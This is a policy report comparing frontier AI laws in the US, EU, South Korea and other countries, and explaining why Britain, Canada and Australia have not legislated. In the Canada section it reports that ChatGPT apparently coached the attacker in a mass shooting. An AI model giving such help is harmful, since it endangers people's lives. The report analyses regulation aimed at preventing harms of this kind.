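While Republicans controlled Congress, Democrats could offer them and the industry preemption of state laws in return for federal safety duties. Now that the elections have given Democrats a majority, they have less need to make that offer. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

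Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Doing so could make the bill easier to pass in the House but harder to enact, since Democrats lack the votes to override a veto and Trump's administration has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might be wise to align their proposals with the White House's March recommendations. Those recommendations call for the kind of preemption that Trahan's rewrite would give up. Other Democrats want to go much further, including those who support the ban on superintelligence proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar.

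Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House in January. Crowell & Moring reports that his federal agenda includes whistleblower protections, independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them.

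## What have South Korea and other countries taken from EU and American rules?

The European Union and South Korea have each put frontier rules into force as part of a much larger AI law, while Congress has been debating a national frontier law. The Korean government chose the American compute threshold over the European one. Other countries that have followed the EU have mostly adopted its rules on uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, rather than its rules for frontier models.

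### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act is best known for sorting uses of AI by risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act*, the EU law bans eight practices, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Some other uses require only disclosure, and the rest carry no duties. The part that resembles American frontier laws is a separate chapter that regulates general-purpose models, whatever people use them for.

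That chapter has two tiers. The lower tier covers every general-purpose model on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. A model's provider is the company that offers it under its own name, wherever that company is based. The provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

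The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, includes actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It is much broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk because it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes of any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission can also designate a model for the tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists some of the factors the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the quality or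 size of the data set.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that the model is less capable than the figure suggests. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold and end if the Commission agrees with the provider, so a provider cannot delay them by disputing them.

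The Act also requires the Commission to change the threshold when technology makes that necessary. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set it at 10^25.

Providers in the upper tier must also test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt from some lower-tier duties but not from these.

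### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. Independent experts wrote a more detailed, voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to justify their own method. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

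The chapter's first commitment is a safety framework. The developer divides each systemic risk into tiers of severity, explains which tiers it considers acceptable and describes the protections it would need at each one. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it.

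Before release, the developer identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and assesses the risks again. At least once a year, it checks whether the framework is good enough and whether staff have followed it.

Under both the Code and California's SB 53, a company largely decides for itself how much risk to accept. But the Code requires the framework to be "state-of-the-art" and the company to justify its criteria to a regulator, which partly addresses ARI's complaint about empty frameworks.

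The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but the EU AI Act still binds them if they offer a covered model in the EU.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Any legislature that borrowed from this chapter before August 2026 therefore borrowed rules that the Commission had not yet enforced.

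### How South Korea built its AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, six months after the EU enacted its own AI law. The Act merged 19 bills. *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note on the vote by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, attributes five of them to members of the governing party, twelve to the opposition and two to members from both sides. The government promulgated the Act in January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

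The Korean Act's stated purpose is both to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양 [Yang], 2025), an article from a Korean state research institute, divides AI laws into a European type centred on rights and an American type centred on industry. It describes the Korean Act as a mixture that leans towards industry.

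*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that Korean lawmakers make a similar point, saying that 80–90% of the Act promotes AI rather than restricting it. The contents list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) suggests a lower share. The chapter on developing AI and its industry has 17 of the Act's 46 articles, or 37%, covering subjects such as training data, start-ups, data centres and regional clusters of AI companies. The lawmakers' figure is plausible only if it counts nearly every article that places no duty on businesses. Only one article deals specifically with the safety of the largest models.

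The Korean law's rules on "high-impact AI" look the most European. Like the EU's high-risk list, the Korean list includes hiring, education, biometrics and essential infrastructure. Both laws require risk management, documentation and human oversight.

But the Korean Act bans no uses of AI, and it divides duties differently between the company that develops a system and the company that uses it to provide a service. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the government's guidelines also leave out many systems whose output a person properly reviews before making the final decision. In January 2026 the government said no domestic service yet counted as high-impact, as Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

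### Article 32 and the choice of 10^26

The frontier rules are in Article 32, which applies to AI systems whose training compute exceeds a level set by presidential decree. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to manage risks and safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The decree adds two conditions to the compute threshold. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that a system is covered only if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, uses cutting-edge technology and is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. (Eichen and Lee both describe the threshold as operations per second, the same mistake that CSIS makes.)

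The EU and Korean laws therefore use compute thresholds differently. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the provider can rebut this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Article 32 of Korea's law cannot apply to a model below its threshold, however dangerous the model is, and may not apply to one above it. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside Article 32.

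| | EU AI Act and Code | South Korea | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 | At least 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Effect of crossing it | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can rebut | Meets one of three conditions | Basic duties apply; heavier ones also depend on revenue |
| Can officials cover a smaller model? | Yes, by designating it | No, unless they change the decree | No |
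| Main recipient of safety documents | AI Office | Ministry of Science and ICT | The public |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 30 million won (about $20,000) | $1 million per violation |

The Assembly had left the threshold to a decree, so the ministry had to choose it. On 17 September 2025 officials presented a draft that set it at 10^26. According to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, the figure reflected a US national security memorandum and was less strict than the EU's. An unofficial translation of the ministry's November press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025), also mentions the American standard. Its annex cites the EU's 10^25 and the 10^26 in California's new law.

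Newsom signed SB 53 twelve days after the September briefing, so the Korean figure cannot have come from the enacted California law. Officials could have seen the figure in the bill, which was already public, but the source reported at the time was federal. By November they could cite a current American law, which was useful because Trump had revoked the executive order that introduced the figure.

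The ministry considered both thresholds and chose the higher one, so this is a clear case of a government rejecting a European rule. The press release attributes the choice to regulatory trends abroad and advances in AI. It also describes the whole decree as focused on "promoting rather than regulating", and the minister presented it as a step towards making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Economic competition is therefore a likely motive. The choice had a substantial effect, since Epoch AI estimates that most models above the EU's threshold fall below Korea's.

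The ministry's non-binding guidelines may draw more on European rules. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Korean guidelines also use one third, but of the model's parameters retrained (Eichen writes "retaining", probably a slip for "retraining"). The matching fraction suggests that Korean officials had read the European guidance, though one third is a natural threshold to choose.

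In other respects the guidelines are stricter than the American state laws. Developers must update their risk assessments every quarter, using a team independent of the people who build and sell the model. They must report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours, describe their initial response within seven days, and explain within 15 days how they resolved it.

### A representative rule from Korean law

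Foreign AI companies with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative if they exceed 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in AI revenue, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. The representative submits the company's safety results under Article 32 and deals with the ministry.

The drafters of Korea's AI decree had a domestic model for requiring foreign providers to appoint a representative, though the EU requires this too. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* traces the rule's revenue and user limits to Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, except for the limit on AI revenue, which is new. Asia Business Daily likewise reports that the ministry followed existing Korean laws on privacy and communications networks. Korea may have borrowed the idea from abroad when it wrote those earlier laws.

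### Small fines, a grace period and no covered models

Companies can be fined up to 30 million won for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an order from the ministry, according to Cooley. Breaking Article 32 is not itself punishable by a fine, so a frontier developer that skipped its risk assessment would first be ordered to correct the failure, and could be fined only if it ignored the order. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million, about 15,000 times the maximum Korean fine.

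The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. A company that defied the order would face the same fine of about $20,000, whereas defying a similar order under the FRONTIER Act would bring penalties of $10 million a day. A company that wants to keep doing business in Korea may still comply.

Even these penalties are mostly on hold. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, and its terms became more lenient as the start date approached. In September 2025 officials said they would suspend fines but could still investigate companies and order corrections. By early 2026 they had largely suspended investigations too, except in serious cases such as a death or a human rights violation. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, describes the ministry's approach as "minimum regulation".

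Article 32 may not have applied to anyone when it took effect. Jie reports that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Epoch AI estimates that three models released by then were above 10^26. Both could be right if those models did not meet one of the other two conditions. The ministry may also have used different estimates.

The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had already applied for more than five months when Korean officials called their own frontier duties a world first, although the Commission could not yet enforce the EU duties. Korea has a better claim to be the first single country to put such duties into national law.

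Critics disagree about whether the Act requires too much or too little. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, called the Act's compute threshold blunt and argued for judging AI by performance instead of paperwork. CCIA (2025) opened its comments on the draft decree with concerns about transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments, but not the frontier threshold. Lee reports that civil society groups found the thresholds ineffective and the penalties too weak. For frontier developers, the complaint that the Act requires too little is stronger, since it has so far placed almost no burden on them.

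### What other countries took

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), which is still being updated, recorded activity in the parliaments of 68 countries by 25 May 2026. Far fewer countries have frontier rules. The total is a poor measure of how far AI laws have spread because it includes inquiries, seminars and debates. Burkina Faso's entry, for example, describes a question to a minister and a bill that the government had yet to submit.

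| Type of rule | Where | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for frontier models | European Union | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| | South Korea | In force; fines suspended |
| Risk tiers, with no frontier duties identified | Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024; Chamber of Deputies considering it |
| | Vietnam | Law enacted in 2025; list of high-risk systems issued in June 2026 |
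| | Malaysia | Government consulted on a bill in July 2026 |
| Neither identified | Taiwan | Law in force since January 2026 |
| | Kenya | Bill introduced in the Senate in February 2026 |
| | China | Administrative rules; no general AI statute |

Brazil is the clearest case of EU influence. The tracker describes its Bill 2338/2023 as inspired by the AI Act, with strict rules for high-risk systems and a new regulator. Brazil's place in the table is provisional, because the bill follows the AI Act so closely that it could also adopt the chapter on general-purpose models. The tracker says the AI Act also influenced Morocco, Peru and Türkiye, but through the risk-based approach and ethical guidelines, not the frontier rules.

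Vietnam's law requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before anyone puts them into service, much as EU law does for some products. The government's list of these systems, described in Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), covers six sectors and includes surgical robots, automated lending decisions and 31 kinds of transport system. It also includes systems that decide who qualifies for benefits under policies on ethnic and religious affairs, which suggests that officials adapted the category to Vietnam's administration.

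Vietnamese officials were also reading Korean law. In October 2025 the justice ministry's website, the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal, published a summary called *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea*. The summary shows interest in the Korean Act but doesn't show that Vietnam borrowed from it. Vietnam's high-risk list could have come from Europe, Korea or both.

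Malaysia's proposal uses the EU's label "unacceptable risk", but it would ban systems developed or deployed with intent to cause harm, whereas the EU bans a list of practices. Systems that could cause harm without such intent would be high-risk. The proposal defines harm as death, bodily injury, a breach of written law or the loss of a fundamental liberty under Malaysia's constitution. A new authority would receive incident reports, but Simmons & Simmons' summary mentions no compute threshold or separate duties for frontier developers.

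Taiwan's law, like Korea's, is called an AI Basic Act, but the shared title reveals little. Taiwan's took effect eight days earlier. Digital Policy Alert's *Basic Law on Artificial Intelligence* records that it puts the National Science and Technology Council in charge, and GoTrust's *Taiwan Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, a technology vendor's account, describes it as a statement of principles. Kenya's bill applies to "providers" and "deployers", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, including design requirements was introduced to Senate* (2026). The EU AI Act uses the same terms, but they are now so common that they are weak evidence of borrowing.

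China regulates AI mostly through government agencies. According to the tracker, the country's comprehensive framework is the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, which were issued by agencies rather than passed by the legislature. Legal scholars have drafted a general AI law, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* lists as proposed but not enacted. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to follow the EU. So far, American states have enacted frontier AI laws and China's legislature has not, though the American laws took little from the EU's.

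### Has a Brussels effect appeared for frontier rules?

The *de jure* Brussels effect, in which other governments enact rules similar to the EU's, is visible in risk tiers but barely so in rules for frontier models. Korea is the only one of these countries whose frontier rules might show it. Article 32 sits in a broad AI law, protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and has companies report to a regulator, which is all consistent with European influence. But the ministry rejected the EU's threshold, and the decree has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate smaller models. Korea's frontier rules are better described as a Korean design with an American threshold.

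Timing explains part of the difference. When the Korean Assembly and the Brazilian Senate voted in December 2024, the EU's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply and the Code was still in draft. The risk tiers, however, had been public since the Commission's first proposal.

Domestic need probably also matters. Almost every country has employers, banks and hospitals that might misuse AI, but very few have a frontier developer. A country without one can still regulate foreign models, as Korea does, but its regulator would deal with companies that have most of their staff and computers abroad.

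The *de facto* form, where companies apply EU rules worldwide, may be stronger. Most leading American developers have signed the Code's safety chapter. CSET suggested in July 2025 that the chapter might indicate which practices will shape expectations of frontier developers around the world.

But signing the Code does not show that a company changed its behaviour outside Europe. Many signatories had other reasons to write safety frameworks, including the Seoul commitments and California's law. Better evidence would be a safeguard that a company introduced to satisfy the Code and then kept in models it sold only outside Europe.

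Brazil and Malaysia could still provide a clearer test of the *de jure* effect. Brazil's Chamber was still considering its bill in May 2026, and Malaysia's government had not introduced one when its consultation closed on 31 July. Two days later the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's frontier duties, so legislators in both countries may be able to see how those duties work before they vote.

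## Why have Britain, Canada and Australia not passed a frontier AI law?

By early December 2026, South Korea had a frontier AI law but Britain, Canada and Australia did not, although each of the three had planned or introduced AI legislation in recent years. British ministers keep postponing a bill that Labour promised in 2024. Canada's government abandoned a broad AI bill and turned to chatbots and privacy. Australia's government gave up plans for an AI Act in 2025 but announced in July 2026 that it would legislate, mostly on data centres and copyright.

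### Britain's missing bill

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. As it closed, the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said binding requirements would "likely be necessary" eventually. But he thought legislation was slow and should rest on evidence from the government's new safety institute, as Heren reported in *AI should be seen as a 'co-pilot'*.

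Labour went further in its 2024 election manifesto. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes its promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, and in December 2024 Caputo and colleagues reported that the new government was developing a frontier bill. They expected most of the burden to fall on international companies rather than on the smaller British firms that build products on their models. They suggested Britain rely on trusted foreign regulators where it could, while keeping the power to act in an emergency against any company whose systems could seriously harm the country.

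The British government never introduced the bill. In the LabourList article, a Labour supporter calling for regulation blames "competing priorities" for the delay. That explains little, because a government chooses its own priorities. Parliament spent a good deal of time on AI, but mostly on copyright, which dominated the last stages of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, according to Mondaq.

Another possible reason is that ministers wanted to stay close to Washington. BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* reports that in February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign a summit statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which Canada signed. But refusing to sign a general statement is weak evidence of why a government held back a bill on a different subject.

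Pressure for a bill in Britain grew after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill to deal with threats to human rights, and peers complained that the promised law had not appeared. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, the government refused to support Alex Sobel's private member's bill to ban superintelligence, saying it was not the "right approach", but was considering narrower measures on national security. A month later Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

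Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation. Mondaq reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute before release. The decision exposed a weakness in Sunak's plan to gather evidence from testing before legislating, because without a law, a company can keep its model out of the tests.

### Burnham's proposal for a Manchester Compact

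Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was nearing a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the letter as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

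Burnham's main response was international. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and he wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for it:

- People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
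- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third guardrails closely resemble the incident reporting in the American state laws and the audits in the Illinois law, so Burnham does not seem to object to the content of frontier laws. He wants other countries to agree to the principles first, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that dedicated British legislation will come only after that.

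The best argument for this order is that some controls do little good if only one country adopts them. Mondaq argues that an emergency shutdown power, which the government had rejected, would work only if countries agreed when and how to use it. The argument is much weaker for incident reports, since California receives them without anyone else's agreement.

The timetable is also slow. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* puts the Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027. Burnham said the world could not wait that long, and the AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Mondaq expects the next King's Speech, which sets out the government's bills for a new session, in late 2027 at the earliest. A government can introduce a bill between speeches, but if Burnham waits for both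 the compact and the speech, a frontier law is unlikely before 2028.

The compact may also fail. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The G20 works by consensus, so if a British bill has to wait for the compact, Trump can delay it by withholding his agreement.

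Meanwhile, the British government is pursuing a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and extend cyber security rules to data centres. These duties would fall on organisations that an AI-assisted attacker might target, not on the AI's developer. Ministers also put £500 million into AI testing, cyber defences and protection for public services.

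Companies have also offered more promises. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 4 December) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others had agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles". A British foundation drafted the principles after King Charles III invited people to Scotland to discuss AI.

Liam Byrne, one of the MPs who questioned Burnham, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne says many of the prime minister's principles were already in a report on AI safety that his committee had published a fortnight earlier. MPs had evidently persuaded the government on many of the principles, or at least reached the same view, but they had not secured a bill.

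### Canada let one AI bill die and introduced others

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of a larger bill called C-27, would have regulated "high-impact" systems, with duties including record-keeping, transparency and monitoring. According to *Canada's AI task force is split* (Hemmadi, 2026), it singled out systems used in sensitive settings. That makes AIDA closer to the EU's rules on high-risk uses than to California's frontier law.

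AIDA died in January 2025, not by a vote but because Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and the bills still before it. Trudeau told a Paris summit the next month that AI needed guardrails, but warned against "heavy-handed" regulation. Evan Solomon, the AI minister under Trudeau's successor Mark Carney, later promised not to reintroduce the bill (Osman, 2026, *Solomon says new laws will address Canada's AI trust deficit*).

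Solomon had appointed a task force to advise on a new AI strategy, and its members disagreed about what should replace AIDA. Benjamin Bergen, who then led a lobby group for growing technology companies, argued that Canada was too late to shape the most advanced models and too early to regulate uses that did not yet exist. Daniel Debow, chair of the group Build Canada, feared that new rules could "stifle AI adoption" and wanted officials to apply existing laws. Joelle Pineau of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, also wanted to start from existing laws, with guidelines on how companies should test for and report risks.

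Shelly Bruce, who used to run Canada's signals intelligence agency, proposed something much closer to a frontier law. She wanted minimum security rules for companies running large or widely used models, independent assessments, and mandatory reports of "critical incidents and near-misses". Bergen's argument is not much of an objection to her proposal. Canada may have little influence over how American companies train their models, but it can make them report failures as a condition of doing business there, much as South Korea has tried to do.

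The government chose neither Bruce's plan nor Debow's. By June 2026 it had introduced four bills on digital harms:

- Bill C-34 covers social media and AI chatbots.
- Bill C-36 updates privacy law for private companies and carries stiff fines.
- Another bill would ban deepfakes in elections.
- The fourth would make it a crime to share sexualised deepfakes of people without their consent.

Solomon said he was "extremely confident" that the four would protect children, personal information and privacy. He also kept the previous government's voluntary AI code, which 46 companies had signed.

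Bill C-34 would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have a plan for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The bill became more urgent because an attacker killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. In September the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had coached the attacker.

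The bill's main ideas probably did not come from the shooting. Taylor Owen, the McGill academic who in June described Canada as learning from other countries' chatbot rules, had recommended a digital safety regulator in a late 2025 task force memo. Another task force member, Doyin Adeyemi, had recommended California's chatbot rules by name. So Canada was willing to look to California for AI policy, but the advice it took was about how chatbots treat their users.

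The chatbot duties would apply to some frontier developers, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but presumably not to models that a company used only internally. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Osman that the government had yet to explain how it would regulate AI tools themselves. He also expected the new regulator to take at least 18 months to set up after C-34 passed, and nobody could enforce the rules before then. The bill was still before Parliament at the end of September.

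### What Canada signed in Paris

Canada has supported stricter rules abroad than it has proposed at home. On 21 September 2026 Carney endorsed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched by the leaders of Finland and Norway. Its supporters ask companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluations (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). When reporters asked Solomon two days later whether Canada was leading on the subject, he pointed to the planned chatbot rules and to $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

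On 9 November Canada joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that President Emmanuel Macron of France had organised. It commits governments and companies to the following:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and will publish the findings that are not sensitive.
- Developers will disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks. Where it is "appropriate and proportionate", they will support testing by independent evaluators.
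- Developers will build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- Everyone will share information about serious incidents, and will explore whether a new body for cooperation would help.
- Governments will offer whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns without retaliation.

Governments also recognise a need to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. The shutdown commitment goes beyond SB 53 and resembles part of the vetoed SB 1047, except that no authority can punish a company for ignoring it.

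Official sources disagree about who signed the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. These three may have joined later, since the declaration was open to new endorsements, according to the Canadian page. But ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), reporting on a French government statement, lists the same nine countries as those whose leaders attended the meeting. Someone may have mistaken a list of participants for a list of signatories.

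The UK government's own account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), describes Burnham's part in the meeting but does not mention a signature, so the Dutch list alone does not establish that Britain signed.

Both lists of companies include Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Stanciuc also reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked enforcement power, and that it sets no shared limits on risk. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* likewise found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

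The declaration also depends on national rules, because it calls for strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. In a country that has set no frontier standards, this amounts to very little. The word "recognised" would let Canada adopt someone else's standards, such as the EU's Code of Practice, which would be easier than writing its own. Canada would still need a law to make companies follow them.

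### Australia changed course twice

Australia has relied on existing laws and voluntary guidance, including ethics principles from 2019 and an AI safety standard from 2024. In 2024 the government also proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. In 2025 it dropped its plans for a dedicated AI Act like the EU's, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The National AI Plan of December 2025 confirmed the change, favouring voluntary guidance and narrow amendments to existing laws over a single new framework, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

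That policy lasted about seven months. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, which a new Office of AI in his department will write. Legislation is due in early 2027. Albanese said that dealing with AI one issue at a time had been natural until then, but that Australia now needed a coordinated approach. He warned against handing the country's sovereignty and security to "foreign monopolies". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, was not surprised by the reversal because she thinks voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot".

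The announcement came about a week before news of the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot explain the reversal. The content of the standards suggests other causes. Large data centres would have to pay for their own new power supply, reduce their electricity use when the grid needs it, and use water efficiently. Developers would need artists' and journalists' permission to train models on their work. These rules address electricity bills, water and creative workers' incomes, which matter to voters whether or not AI causes a catastrophe.

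As announced, Australia's standards mainly concern data centres and copyright, though the government could use two phrases in the announcement to justify duties on frontier developers. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* promises a framework for "large data centres and AI training", and lists safety among the requirements that companies would have to show they meet. But it mentions no compute threshold, safety framework or incident reports for dangerous models. Rules for data centres in Australia would also not cover a model trained overseas and sold in Australia.

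Five days later ministers published a separate list of consumer safety priorities. One is a "digital duty of care", which would make AI companies design their products to be safe and act early against possible harm. Like Canada's chatbot bill, the duty could apply to frontier developers, but as sellers of consumer products. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* also says that the country's new AI Safety Institute has started testing frontier systems, but does not mention any power to make companies hand those systems over.

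On 20 August both houses of Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and gave it until 30 November to report. It could examine any AI issue, including national security and whether existing laws were adequate, but its main subjects were productivity, obstacles to using AI, Australia's own AI capabilities, and jobs. A month later Albanese endorsed the Call for Control, so he too was asking for mandatory testing of frontier models internationally while planning a law at home that did not mention testing.

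Critics in Australia mostly wanted different things from the standards. The head of the data centre industry's association said the details would decide whether the standards attracted or deterred investment. Sue Keay, who directs an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said the announcement offered too little strategy and too little public money for developing AI in Australia. Their comments to Information Age were not about the missing frontier duties.

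### Delay, rejection and substitution

| | Britain | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest approach to a frontier law | Promised bill on the most powerful models | AIDA, on high-impact systems | Mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI |
| What happened to it | Government has not introduced it | Died in January 2025; minister refused to revive it | Government dropped it in 2025 |
| Laws the government is pursuing | Cyber security | Chatbots, privacy and deepfakes | Data centres, copyright and a digital duty of care |
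| Position on frontier duties | International agreement first | Supports them abroad; no bill at home | Supports them abroad; none announced at home |
| Next step | G20 summit in November 2027 | Parliament to decide on C-34 | Legislation planned for early 2027 |

Britain has delayed binding rules but not renounced them, and ministers of both main parties have said they will be needed. Canada and Australia each rejected a broad AI law on the European model, but neither is known to have considered and rejected a bill like California's. Both then replaced the broad law with laws on harms that voters already experience, and those laws are not evidence that frontier rules had spread.

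A shortage of domestic frontier developers does not explain why these countries have not passed a law. All three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations came from American companies, so in any of these countries a law using that threshold would have applied only to foreign developers. The same was true in South Korea, which legislated anyway. Britain also has more at stake than the other two because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

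Competition between countries is a better explanation for Britain than for Canada or Australia. If every G20 country accepted the same duties, a British law would not make Britain a worse place to develop or release a model. But Burnham has not given this as a reason, so the only evidence is that the policy is consistent with that motive. In Canada, the worry was less about losing laboratories than about discouraging ordinary businesses from using AI. According to Carney, only 12% of them use it. Competition explains Australia's position poorly. Albanese wants investment from frontier companies but plans to impose new costs on the data centres they would build, because he believes Australia's land, energy and skilled workers let it set the terms.

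Little evidence suggests that any of the three countries learned from the results of foreign frontier laws. The main laws were too new to have many results, and neither Solomon nor Albanese cited a failure abroad when explaining a decision. Canada seems to have been influenced by its own failure instead.

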